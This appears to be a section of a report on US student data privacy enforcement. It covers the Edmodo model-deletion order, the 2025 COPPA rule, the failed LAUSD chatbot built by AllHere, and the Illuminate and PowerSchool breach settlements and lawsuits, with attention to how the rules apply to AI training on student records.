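The order also gave Edmodo 90 days to destroy any "Affected Work Product", defined as models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with personal information that Edmodo collected from children without proper consent from a parent or school. Within the same 90 days, Edmodo had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material only where a law, court order or government request required it, and then had to list what it was keeping and why.

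The phrase "in part" makes the remedy severe. A company that trained a model on a million essays collected lawfully and a thousand collected unlawfully would lose the whole model. The order makes no exception for a company that removes the influence of the children's data from a model, if that is technically possible.

In 2019, the FTC required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. It imposed similar duties on the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a children's diet app in 2022. Edmodo appears to be the first education technology company to receive such an order.

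Edmodo probably had little data left to destroy, since it had ended its US service around September 2022, nine months before the order. Any data that remained was most likely in old accounts. Edmodo had to delete the data in every account for which no parent or school gave fresh consent within 60 days. Schools that no longer used the platform had little reason to respond, so the rule should have emptied nearly all of those accounts.

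Neither the order nor the FTC's announcement identifies a particular model. If Edmodo had trained software to choose advertisements or recommend material for American classrooms, that software had already lost its users. The order does not cover services that Edmodo provided to foreign governments, so the company may still have had a business that could use a model, but the FTC did not allege that it had moved one there. Edmodo had to send its sworn statements to the FTC, not to schools or parents, and the order does not require anyone to publish them. Parents cannot tell from the order whether the company destroyed any models.

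The FTC secured the model deletion requirement from Edmodo, which could not pay its fine and had little reason to fight over models for a closed service. Deleting models would cost far more for a vendor with a working AI tutor and paying districts. The requirement would also be harder to impose on such a vendor, which would probably have signed agreements and could argue that schools had authorised the training.

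### The 2025 COPPA rule

The FTC's revision of the COPPA Rule, the regulations under the statute, applies to many more companies than the Edmodo order, which binds only one. The commissioners approved the revision in January 2025. It was the first major one since 2013, and most companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply.

The new rule explicitly forbids companies to keep children's personal information indefinitely. A company must publish a retention policy in its online privacy notice that states why it collects the information, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it. This closely resembles Edmodo's schedule without the one-year limit. A vendor could choose three years if it could justify that, but a parent or reporter could now hold it to the published date. The Student Privacy Pledge's open-ended wording on retention would not satisfy the rule.

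The second change requires a company to get separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. When it published the rule, the FTC explained that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral. A reading app therefore cannot require parents to let an AI company train on recordings of their children's voices as a condition of using the app.

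COPPA's separate consent for disclosure to third parties does not apply when a vendor trains its own model. The vendor still needs ordinary parental consent, which a parent may give by accepting a notice that mentions product development among many other uses. Sending an essay to an AI company so that its model can comment on it is presumably integral to a writing tutor, so it would not need separate consent either. COPPA also covers only children under 13, which leaves out most secondary school students, and it does not cover properly de-identified essays because they are not personal information.

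The FTC left open whether to write school authorisation into the rule. Its draft, published in January 2024, would have let a school consent for parents under a written agreement that limited use of the data to educational purposes and kept the data under the school's direct control. Those purposes included improving the authorised service, provided that the improvement was directly related to it. Under that wording, a vendor would have had a good argument for training a tutor on the essays of the children who used it, but a poor one for training a general chatbot on them.

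The FTC dropped this part from the final rule because the U.S. Department of Education was planning to amend the FERPA regulations, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. Schools and vendors still depend on the FTC's existing guidance as a result. Training a general AI model is hard to describe as an educational purpose, so a parent would probably have to consent before a vendor could pass essays to an AI company for that use. It remains unsettled whether a school can authorise a vendor to train the vendor's own product on the essays.

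### The Los Angeles chatbot

AllHere, founded in Boston in 2016, mainly sold a text-messaging system that prompted the families of absent students. In 2023 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the country, hired it under a contract worth about $6.2 million to build "Ed", a chatbot with the face of an animated sun. Ed would use each student's grades, attendance, test results and special education services to answer questions from students and parents. Michael Feldstein, an education technology consultant quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), guessed that connecting so many school systems could cost ten times what the district was paying.

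Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent, launched Ed on March 20, 2024, and said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools. The district later said that a small number of schools had tried it with a sample of students and parents.

The contract included terms that many districts would have welcomed. AllHere had to follow the district's information security policies and could not store student data outside the United States without written consent. The district owned the chatbot, Ed, and would receive a 2 percent royalty if AllHere sold it to other districts. The company also agreed to train Ed to recognise sensitive information and discourage families from typing it in.

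Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024, said that the real problem was what the software itself put into each prompt, which families could not control. He made these claims to district officials, the district's inspector general and the state education department, and then to a reporter, as Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, recounts:

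- Ed included personal information about the student in every prompt, even when the question did not call for it.
- It shared prompts unnecessarily with other companies, which logged them.
- It sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad, in countries including Japan, Sweden and Australia.

Whiteley gave The 74, the education news site that broke the story, source code in which a Microsoft AI service handled prompts on foreign servers. When prompted with "Hello", the chatbot supplied the student's grades, progress towards graduation and other personal details. Whiteley later said that Ed processed the data of every student in a household to answer a question about one, so a mother of ten who asked about her youngest son's timetable would have sent information about all ten children.

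If the claims are right, AllHere broke several of the district's rules. A 2017 policy barred contractors from disclosing sensitive information without parents' consent, and guidelines from April 2024 prohibited putting confidential information into AI prompts. AllHere's conduct would also have violated its contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024).

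Whiteley had lost his job and described AllHere as an abusive place to work, so he had reason to think badly of it. But he knew the code, shared it, and warned officials before the company's troubles became public. The location of the servers is the weakest basis for a contract claim, because the clause that the district cited covers storing data abroad, and Whiteley mostly described processing it there. A server can process a prompt without storing it. His claim about logging therefore matters most, because a log kept in Sweden is stored data. He did not allege that anyone had trained a model on the students' records.

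A parent who asked the chatbot about a bus route could not tell from its reply which companies had received the prompt or which country's servers had processed it. Whiteley thought the district should have audited the software, and asked how smaller districts would manage if Los Angeles could not. He said none of the three agencies replied to his warnings. The inspector general's investigators interviewed him on July 2, 2024, the day after the press published the warnings, according to Keierleber (2024) in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*.

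### The collapse and the inquiries

On June 14, 2024, AllHere announced on its website that it had furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees. Its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district gave conflicting accounts of what happened to Ed. In late June a spokesperson said the service would continue, but in early July the district said it had unplugged the chatbot on June 14. The 74 asked for documents showing this and received no reply. By then the district had paid AllHere $3 million.

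AllHere went into bankruptcy in September 2024. In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). Prosecutors accuse her of cheating investors of nearly $10 million. She pleaded not guilty.

On February 25, 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office. People who saw the warrant said it concerned AllHere, according to *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026). The same day, agents searched the Florida home of a sales consultant who had represented the company and had known Carvalho for years. Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and as of June 2026 prosecutors had not charged him or the consultant. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD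 Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) reviews the other inquiries as of March 2026, and *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reports the latest news of the federal investigation.

| Inquiry | Subject | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecution in Manhattan | Smith-Griffin's alleged fraud on investors | The court postponed hearings three times in 2025 while the two sides discussed a resolution; no activity on the file from late September 2025 to March 2026 |
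| FBI investigation | Carvalho's dealings with one or more contractors | Carvalho resigned on June 21, 2026; the investigation continues, with no announced timetable |
| District inspector general | Handling of student data | Opened in July 2024; the office's 2024 and 2025 reports do not mention AllHere, and the inspector general left at the end of 2025 |
| District task force | What went wrong with the contract | Carvalho expected results in about three months; none had appeared 19 months later |
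| Miami-Dade school district | A separate contract, for text messages, that AllHere abandoned | Moved in November 2024 to bar the company from its business for three years |

The two inquiries with real powers are about money. Prosecutors could prove their allegation that Smith-Griffin lied to investors without establishing where any student's records went, and a finding that the contract was improperly awarded would not establish that either. Only the inspector general set out to examine the data, and after two years families in Los Angeles had no public finding on whether Whiteley was right.

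### Student data in a bankruptcy

In late June 2024, the district said that several companies were interested in buying AllHere. In July, its position was that student data in Ed would keep the same protections "regardless of what happens to AllHere as a company". That is legally sound, since a contractor's duties continue after it stops paying its staff. But deleting the data requires someone with access to it, and a district trying to enforce that duty needs someone at the company to respond.

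Bankruptcy makes both problems worse. A filing halts most lawsuits against the company, so a district seeking a court order to have records deleted would usually need the bankruptcy judge's permission first. A district that claims damages joins the company's other creditors. AllHere's largest creditor was the sales consultant, who claimed a disputed $630,000 commission. The person in charge of the bankrupt company has a duty to raise money for creditors by selling what it owns, and a customer database can be one of its more valuable assets.

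ConnectEDU, a Boston company that ran a website where high school students planned for college and careers, filed for bankruptcy in the spring of 2014, within weeks of inBloom's announcement that it would close. It held names, dates of birth, addresses and other details of millions of students. In its privacy policy, it had promised to notify users before any sale of the company and let them delete their data.

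The planned sale did not clearly provide for the promised notice and chance to delete data. In May 2014 Jessica Rich, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to the bankruptcy court that selling the data without notice could breach the promise and amount to deception. She proposed that users get the notice and the chance to delete, or that the company destroy the information. The letter was a request to the judge, and the FTC did not sue. ConnectEDU's businesses went to new owners that year, and Education Week reported in December that millions of student records had gone with them.

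ConnectEDU's students at least had a promise that addressed the situation. Since 2005, US bankruptcy law has also restricted sales of personal information by a company whose privacy policy rules out such transfers. The sale must be consistent with the policy, or a judge must approve it after a hearing, normally with advice from a privacy ombudsman. But the law covers only information that individuals give a company to get a product or service mainly for personal, family or household use. That includes what a teenager enters when signing up to a college-planning site, though it may not include records that a district sends to its contractor.

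A district's best argument against the sale would be that it owns the student data under the National Data Privacy Agreement, and a bankrupt company cannot sell what it does not own. The district would still have to learn of the bankruptcy, hire a lawyer and act before the sale closed. It would be far safer if the vendor held little data by then, either because the district had ordered deletions every summer or because the software had never stored the records.

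The district would probably not own a grading model that the vendor had trained on de-identified essays, so a buyer could acquire the model along with the company's name and code. The model may be the only part of a failed AI vendor that anyone wants to buy.

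## Illuminate Education: contract promises and public enforcement

Unlike Edmodo, which had closed its US service before the FTC's order took effect, Illuminate Education still had customers and signed contracts when regulators acted. It sold schools software for taking attendance, giving tests, tracking behaviour and screening for learning disabilities, and it claimed that more than 17 million students relied on it. In its contracts, Illuminate promised to encrypt student data, report breaches quickly, and return or destroy the data when a contract ended. In December 2021 an intruder began stealing records on more than 10 million students, and regulators later alleged that Illuminate had broken all of these promises.

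### The breach

Illuminate stored student records on Amazon's cloud servers, where staff and programs log in with access keys, which are pairs of codes that work much like a username and password. One key belonged to an administrator who left the company in April 2018 (according to the FTC's complaint) or in 2017 (according to the California Attorney General), and nobody cancelled it.

On December 27, 2021, the intruder began trying five stolen keys, and the former administrator's key worked the next day. Illuminate never learned how the intruder got the keys. According to the New York Attorney General's 2025 *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which sets out the state's findings and settlement terms, three of the five had appeared in source code that Illuminate kept in an online repository. The intruder created a new account that bypassed the second login check and copied 787 database backups.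 A monitoring tool recorded 44 suspicious events, but it could not send alerts and nobody read its findings. Illuminate noticed the intrusion on January 8, 2022, when several of its websites went down.

The backups contained names, birth dates, and disciplinary incidents, and showed whether a child was homeless or in foster care. Some California records included codes for conditions such as traumatic brain injury. Illuminate paid a ransom to get the data back, but the intruder did not return all of it, and the company cannot confirm that no copies remain.

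Illuminate began notifying New York schools of the breach on March 25, 2022. THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Data Breach Impacted At Least 24 Districts, 18 Charter Schools* (2022) reported that the state could not check whom the company had missed, because districts choose their own software and the education department did not know how many schools used Illuminate. Two days later the department had a list of 565 affected schools, which came from Illuminate, according to THE Journal's *565 Schools, Over 1M Students Impacted by Illuminate Data Breach* (2022).

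That list was incomplete. Renaissance Learning, which bought Illuminate in April 2022, found more stolen records and contacted further New York schools in September 2023. The state's total rose from about 1.1 million students to 1.7 million. The FTC, which may have counted a different set of notices, said Illuminate first identified nearly 387,000 of the students in October 2023. Their families learned of the theft 21 months after the company did.

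### What Illuminate promised and what regulators alleged

| Subject | Promise | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | To encrypt student data in storage and in transit | Left database backups unencrypted until at least January 2022 |
| Former staff | To close the accounts of departing employees automatically | Left an administrator's key working for more than three years |
| Known weaknesses | To fix them "in a timely manner" | Did not fully adopt a security firm's 2020 advice on accounts and passwords until 2022 |
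| Notice of a breach | Within as little as 24 hours in New York contracts and 48 hours in Connecticut ones | Told most schools between March and July 2022, and some in October 2023 |
| End of contract | To "return or destroy" confidential information | Had no deletion policy until March 2022 and kept former customers' data |

The promises come from contracts with particular districts, so not every customer received all of them. Illuminate also told the public on its website, "We protect your data like it's our own." Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they never went to trial.

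The security firm's warnings look slightly less damning in New York's description than in the FTC's. The FTC alleged that the firm found serious weaknesses in Illuminate's network and graded its security "C". New York specified that the 2020 and 2021 warnings about accounts concerned an internal server outside the cloud, not the system the intruder entered. The warnings did describe the same failing, though, since Illuminate had left unused accounts open.

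The FTC alleged that Illuminate knew by 2021 that it was not deleting data when its contracts required it. The stolen data included records from about 2011 to 2013 belonging to a New York district that was no longer a customer, and records from 2018–2019 belonging to an Illinois district that had never put the product into use. Deleting the records would have protected these children, as would better encryption, and Illuminate had already agreed to deletion in many of its contracts.

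A district could hardly have discovered this by asking, because Illuminate had no full map of the student data it held until after the FTC began investigating. If an official had signed a deletion certificate in 2021, the company could not have reliably checked that it was true.

The FTC and New York both treated Illuminate's broken deletion promise as one of several security failures, not as a separate violation. The FTC's two deception charges concern security and the speed of notice. The case therefore gives less guidance than its facts suggest to a vendor that kept records for years after a contract ended but suffered no theft.

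### The settlement with three states

The three states divided the $5.1 million settlement of November 2025 as follows, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025):

| State | Payment | Students affected | Payment per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $3.25 million | 3 million | $1.08 |
| New York | $1.7 million | 1.7 million | $1.00 |
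| Connecticut | $150,000 | 28,610 | $5.24 |

California also cited a figure of 434,000, which is the number of students whose sensitive information the intruder stole, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The money went to the states. Illuminate had offered affected students 12 months of identity monitoring. A student in ninth grade at the time of the breach would normally have finished high school before any of the states announced a result.

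New York obtained the most detailed terms on retention. When Illuminate drafts a new contract with a school in the state, its first draft must include a promise to delete student data within 90 days of the contract's end, with another 90 days for backups. The company must let schools order the deletion of particular students' data every year, and remind them that they can. It must also audit its own deletions annually and show the results to the state on request. If Illuminate sells a product to another company, that company must accept these duties. ConnectEDU's students lacked this protection.

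However, a district can waive the 90-day limit in writing. Illuminate may also keep data from student information systems (the main databases for enrolment and grades) for up to a year. The duties last seven years.

California relied more on the contracts themselves. The California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* requires Illuminate to report any future breach to a school "in accordance with the terms of its applicable contract", so it sets no deadline for a district whose contract has none. Illuminate must also remind districts to review their stored data whenever they sign or renew a contract. A judge approved the terms that month, according to Mealey's *$3.25 Million Settlement, Injunctive Relief Approved In Student Data Breach Case* (2025).

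### Statutes that had gone unused

The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the case was the first to enforce California's student privacy law and the first to enforce Connecticut's. California approved its law in 2014, 11 years earlier, and Connecticut enacted its own in 2016. During those years, either state could have acted against a vendor that misused student data, if it had known of one.

California sued under a medical privacy law as well as the student privacy statute. It argued that Illuminate was legally equivalent to a health care provider because its software recorded why a child needed special education support. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called this a novel use of the law. The same argument could apply to other vendors whose products record diagnoses.

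California and Connecticut relied on the security provisions of their statutes, so the parts that restrict what companies do with data remain untested. The only substantial precedent on data use is New York's settlement with the College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT and Advanced Placement exams. It was the first major settlement with a contractor under New York's section 2-d, according to Goodwin's *College Board Settles for $750,000 Penalty for Sharing and Selling Student Data* (2024), and it came ten years after the legislature passed the law in response to inBloom.

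Through its Student Search Service, which students could join when they took its exams, the College Board licensed their details to colleges and scholarship programmes that wanted to recruit them. Between 2018 and 2022 it licensed New York students' data to more than 1,000 institutions, according to Bloomberg Law's *College Board Fined Over Licensing New York State Students’ Data* (2024). In 2019 the programme covered more than 237,000 of the state's students, Newsday reported.

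Many of these students had taken the exams at school under contracts between the College Board and their schools or districts, so section 2-d applied. Wilson Sonsini's *Time to Hit the Books for Student Privacy Compliance* (2024) explains that the law bars contractors from sharing identifiable data they receive under such a contract without written consent from a parent, or from a student old enough to give it. A sixteen-year-old's decision to opt in during an exam did not meet this requirement.

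In February 2024 the College Board agreed to pay $750,000 and to stop making money from data it obtained through New York school contracts, according to The Hill's *College Board to pay $750K for selling New York students' SAT data*. *The Urgent Need to Fortify Student Data Security* (2024), from the Empire Center, a New York think tank, puts the revenue from the practice at more than $28 million between 2018 and 2022. If that is right, the penalty was less than 3 percent of the revenue.

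College Board (2024) disputed the state's reading of the law, which it said had "no evident application to standardized testing". It pointed out that it had stopped in-school sign-ups at the education department's request in 2022, before the investigation, and that the state had not found that the programme harmed any student. Because College Board settled, no judge decided who was right.

The College Board case shows that a state can punish a contractor for its own use of student data, even when nobody has stolen any. A case about AI training would start from there. But the College Board had openly offered its service to students and colleges for more than 50 years. A company could train a grading model on student essays and sell it without anyone outside the company learning what data it had used.

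### The FTC's order

The FTC proposed its own settlement in December 2025 and made it final on June 5, 2026. The *Decision and Order* lasts ten years and requires encryption, phishing-resistant login checks and an outside security assessment every two years. Illuminate must also tell the FTC within 14 days if it files for bankruptcy, which addresses a problem that the AllHere case raised.

Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* criticizes the FTC for using general terms while the states demanded specific controls. This is unfair to the FTC's security provisions, which require vulnerability scans every four months. The criticism applies better to the retention provisions, where New York set a period of 90 days and the FTC did not specify a number of days.

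None of the regulators alleged that Illuminate had trained AI on student records. But the order is the FTC's most recent statement of what an education vendor may keep, which raises the question of how it would apply if the company had used old records to train a model, such as one that predicts which students will fall behind.

#### The contract as the measure

The order gave Illuminate 90 days to delete identifiable student information unless it reasonably needed the data to provide products or services under its customer contracts, or a customer had asked it to keep the data. It also bars Illuminate from collecting or processing more than that in future. The order doesn't mention AI, but training a model is a form of processing, so it would stop Illuminate from using a current customer's records to train a model for a product unrelated to its contracts.

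The draft order was looser than the final one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, objected that the draft's wording "could be twisted to permit virtually any secondary processing purpose" (EPIC, 2026). The FTC tightened the wording and added the limit on future collection and use. The agency rejected EPIC's request that Illuminate delete data regardless of what its contracts said, because it wanted to respect schools' day-to-day needs. EPIC still welcomed the result (*FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026).

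The order leaves two gaps on training AI models with student data. First, it allows training if a district agrees to it, whether knowingly or through a clause that lets the vendor "improve" its services. Second, it refers to Illuminate's contracts with its customers in general and doesn't require that one district's data be used only to serve that district. A company could argue that it needs every district's records to provide a prediction tool to all of them. The FTC's letters describe the duty using the phrase "governing customer contracts", which suggests a stricter reading, but the letters are not part of the order.

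The FTC's order helps districts with good contracts. Illuminate's customers had not known that the company was breaking its contracts, and the agency can now seek a fine if Illuminate keeps or uses data beyond what those contracts require.

#### What counts as deletion

The order defines information as deleted when Illuminate no longer keeps it "in retrievable form" and cannot retrieve it "in the normal course of business". This definition works reasonably well for stored records. A backup that engineers can restore is still retrievable, so the definition should cover the kind of files the intruder copied.

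The order's deletion requirement works badly for models. A trained model does not store records that an employee can look up, so a company could destroy the files, keep the model and truthfully say that it had deleted everything. If the model repeated a named student's work in response to an unusual prompt, the FTC could argue that the information was still there, but the company would reply that this was not retrieval in the normal course of business. Illuminate's order, unlike Edmodo's, does not require the company to destroy models. This is understandable, since schools had lawfully given Illuminate the records and the complaint did not involve models.

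The order also relies on Illuminate's own account of the deletion. The company must confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing, but the outside assessor reviews the company's security program and has no duty to check that the old records are gone. Illuminate must publish a retention schedule that covers former customers, so districts that left years ago can at least see what the company says about their data.

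#### De-identified data

The deletion and collection limits do not apply to de-identified data. To use this exemption, Illuminate must have safeguards against re-identification, must not attempt it, and must have procedures that prohibit re-identification by anyone who receives the data, "including by buyers". The FTC evidently expected that Illuminate might sell such data.

The order did not clearly prevent Illuminate from removing the identifying details from a former customer's records during the 90 days and keeping the rest. Illuminate could then use what remained to train any model, for any customer, indefinitely. The order requires no outside review of its method for removing those details, although a file without a name might still describe only one child if it showed a small school, a grade level and a code for a traumatic brain injury.

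#### No fine

The FTC obtained no money from Illuminate. It explained in its letters that it cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the only law it used against the company. The FTC could seek a penalty from Edmodo because COPPA allows fines. Each violation of the order could cost Illuminate up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement of the proposed settlement.

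An anonymous commenter told the FTC that the order mostly required security measures Illuminate should already have had, and that it carried no financial consequence. The FTC answered that strict conditions would deter other companies. Those conditions cost money, but a company that had gained a valuable product from student data might accept them and keep the product. If the students were in high school, where COPPA rarely applies, a vendor that broke its promise not to train on their essays would face no FTC fine for a first offence, so any fine would have to come from a state.

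## PowerSchool: districts and families enforce the terms in court

Regulators brought the cases against Edmodo and Illuminate, but PowerSchool's customers and their students have sued it directly. Because students cannot sue under FERPA, their lawyers have relied on wiretap, contract and negligence claims.

In one of the two largest disputes, students say that Naviance, a PowerSchool website for planning college applications, passed data about their activity to analytics companies. The other arose after criminals stole records on about 50 million people in December 2024.

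### Naviance and the tracking code

High school students use Naviance to research colleges, assess their interests and communicate with their schools. Chicago Public Schools required its students to use it. In August 2023 a Chicago student identified in court papers as Q.J. sued PowerSchool, the analytics company Heap, the city's Board of Education and Hobsons, which used to own Naviance.

Heap sells software that website owners build into their pages to collect technical data about how people use them. According to the complaint, one feature recorded "every click, swipe, tap, pageview and fill". A "fill" is something a user enters in a form. Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026) summarises the allegation that the site sent students' names, ID numbers, photographs, survey answers and other details to Google, Microsoft and Heap. Government Technology's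 *PowerSchool, Chicago Schools Agree to Pay $17.25M Settlement* reports that the suit also accused the school system of failing to oversee its vendors.

PowerSchool and the Board asked Judge Jorge Alonso to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated August 20, let most of the claims continue:

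| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wiretap law | Continued | PowerSchool may have arranged an unlawful interception |
| Federal law on stored communications | Continued | Naviance plausibly serves the public and stores messages in the way the law covers |
| California eavesdropping law | Continued | Heap may have been listening in, not just supplying a tool |
| Illinois eavesdropping and school records laws | Continued | Too early to decide whether they reach conduct in other states |
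| Breach of contract | Continued | Students may be able to enforce the district's contract |
| Violation of constitutional rights | Dismissed | A company does not become part of the government by contracting with a school |
| All claims against Heap | Dismissed | Heap had not targeted Illinois, so the court had no power over it |

The wiretap claim depended on an exception in federal law, which generally lets a party to a communication intercept it unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. PowerSchool argued that it was a party to everything students did on Naviance. Judge Alonso followed several cases in which health care providers had allegedly let tracking companies collect patients' data from their websites. In those cases, misusing legally protected data could itself count as the unlawful purpose. PowerSchool objected that the cases involved medical privacy law, not FERPA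 or the Illinois law on school records, but the judge saw no relevant difference at that stage. A family that cannot sue under FERPA may therefore be able to use a FERPA violation to support a wiretap claim.

The contract claim matters most for data agreements because Q.J. had not signed anything. The 2015 and 2020 contracts were between the school system and the vendor, and Illinois law presumes that outsiders cannot enforce a contract unless the parties clearly meant to benefit them. Judge Alonso thought it plausible that these parties meant to benefit students, because the contracts required the company to serve students directly and protect their data. He added that students might still turn out to be mere users with no rights of their own.

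PowerSchool also argued that the contract let it disclose data to "subcontractors" such as Heap. Q.J. replied that Heap had collected far more than the contract contemplated. The judge postponed the question, and the parties settled before he decided it. A vendor accused of passing essays to an AI company would probably raise the same defence, since most data agreements allow subprocessors.

### The $17.25 million settlement

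The parties agreed on terms on January 23, 2026, and all the defendants denied wrongdoing. The class covers anyone in the United States who logged into Naviance as a student between August 18, 2021 and January 23, 2026. PowerSchool has identified more than 10 million class members, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. Families as far from Chicago as Lower Merion, near Philadelphia, received notices in April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

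The $17.25 million fund comes to about $1.73 for each of the 10 million people in the class, a little more than the dollar per student that Illuminate paid New York. Only those who file a claim share the money. According to the PowerSchool Naviance settlement website, the students' lawyer may seek up to 37 percent of the fund after expenses, and Q.J. may seek up to $5,000. If 2 percent of the class filed claims, each claimant would receive roughly $50.

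Judge Alonso gave preliminary approval on February 27, according to *$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action Over Alleged Interception* (2026). The court later moved the final hearing from June 10 to August 19. The changes to the companies' conduct depend on a final judgment. Three of the changes in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026) are relevant to data agreements.

The first bars PowerSchool for two years from using third-party software in Naviance, including Heap's, Google's and Microsoft's, unless a new "Web Governance Committee" decides that the use is lawful. PowerSchool creates the committee, and the agreement does not require outside members. The limit also exempts data subprocessors such as Amazon Web Services. If PowerSchool added a chatbot to Naviance, it could try to classify the AI company behind the chatbot as an exempt subprocessor.

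The second change is deletion. Heap must delete its main copies of the students' data within ten days of final judgment and its backups within thirty. This is stricter than the National Data Privacy Agreement, which does not mention backups. Google, Microsoft and Hotjar, another analytics company, are not parties to the settlement, so PowerSchool only has to instruct them to delete what they hold. PowerSchool must ask a fifth company, Gainsight, to delete its data only if PowerSchool stops using Gainsight's technology. The clauses cover "data and communications" and do not mention models that any of these companies may have built with them.

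The third change requires the district, for up to four years, to obtain a written statement from every vendor that signs a new contract to handle student records for Chicago's schools. At least once a year, the vendor must state under penalty of perjury that it reasonably believes it is complying with every provision of its contract, after conducting a "reasonable and diligent investigation". Those provisions could include a ban on AI training, and an ordinary security audit would miss a violation of that ban. An executive who has to sign the statement has a personal reason to ask the engineers what they did with the data. But the statement still depends on the vendor's own investigation, and the district would need other evidence to prove it false.

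In return, students give up their claims over the alleged interception and disclosure of their data, including claims they do not yet know about. If a student later learned that Heap had trained a model on the recorded clicks, the release would probably cover that claim too. Students who do nothing receive no money and still lose the right to sue. Only those who asked to leave the class by the deadline keep that right.

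### The theft of December 2024

The breach litigation involves PowerSchool's student information system. The plaintiffs say that PowerSchool cut staff and moved cybersecurity work abroad under the influence of Bain Capital, the private equity firm that bought it, both before and after the sale closed on October 1, 2024. Some of the work went to Movate, a contractor in the Philippines.

On December 20, a criminal group called ShinyHunters allegedly used a Movate employee's stolen login to reach the database through PowerSchool's PowerSource portal. The stolen records included Social Security numbers, medical information, disability records and custody arrangements. PowerSchool discovered the theft on December 28 and told its customers on January 7, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion*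 (2026) takes this account from the complaint. The plaintiffs say PowerSchool did not require a second login check or regular password changes, did not encrypt the records, and let people see data they did not need for their work.

*In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page from Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents the individuals, adds that PowerSchool learned of the breach from the thieves' ransom demand. The company paid, but the thieves kept the data and later used it to extort several school districts.

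By April 2025, students, parents and school staff had filed 55 cases in nine federal districts. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* sent them to one judge, Roger Benitez in San Diego. The individuals and the school districts have since pursued their claims on separate tracks.

On March 18, 2026, Judge Benitez issued four orders rejecting much of what PowerSchool and Bain had argued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026). The individuals could proceed with claims including negligence, deceit and violations of California's privacy laws. They could also pursue Bain, because they had plausibly alleged that it directed cuts that weakened PowerSchool's security. An investor that buys an education vendor and cuts its security budget may therefore be liable for a resulting breach. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck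 With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reported that a week later the judge also let most of the claims against Movate proceed, and put the number of affected districts at 4,700.

Students who sued Illuminate had done much worse in court. A federal judge dismissed their suit in April 2023, partly because they had not plausibly alleged any actual identity theft. The stolen data covered academic records, behaviour and demographic details, but the plaintiffs did not allege that it included Social Security or bank account numbers, according to THE Journal's *Aeries Settles Data Breach Lawsuit for $1.75M; Illuminate Suit is Dismissed* (2023). The PowerSchool plaintiffs did allege the theft of Social Security numbers. The theft of a child's suspension record may do more lasting damage than the theft of an account number, but it is much harder to base a claim for money on it.

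### The districts' contracts and the limits on liability

The districts have the most direct claim because they signed the contracts. KTMC's *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a case page from a law firm on the districts' side, lists PowerSchool's promises to follow industry standards, require multi-factor authentication and regular password changes for its contractors, watch for suspicious activity, and encrypt identifiable data in motion or in use. The thieves entered through a contractor's account and took unencrypted data, so the alleged breach of contract is unusually easy to describe.

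Judge Benitez allowed the districts' contract claims to go forward. He found their case against Bain plausible too, but dismissed it because they had not shown that his court had jurisdiction. The districts filed a new complaint that tries to fix this and adds claims against Movate. Both sides are now exchanging evidence.

A district that proves a breach of contract may still recover little. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor must pay, often at the fees for the previous twelve months, and exclude indirect losses. Memphis-Shelby County Schools, a Tennessee district with 110,000 students, sued PowerSchool in 2025 for negligence, breach of contract and false advertising, after paying the company $21 million over 12 years, according to K-12 Dive. If its contract capped damages at one average year's fees, the district would be limited to $1.75 million, or about $16 per student, to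 cover notices to families, credit monitoring, staff time and lawyers.

Judges rarely decide how much a plaintiff can recover when they rule on a motion to dismiss, so a liability cap would normally matter later, at summary judgment or in settlement talks. The March rulings let the contract claims proceed, but the plaintiffs may still recover little on them. Many states refuse to enforce caps in cases of fraud or gross negligence, so a district has good reason to argue that the vendor both broke its promises and misled it about security.

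A cap in the district's contract does not ordinarily bind students who sue for negligence, because they never agreed to the contract. But a student who claims the benefit of the contract, as Q.J. did, generally has to accept its limits too.

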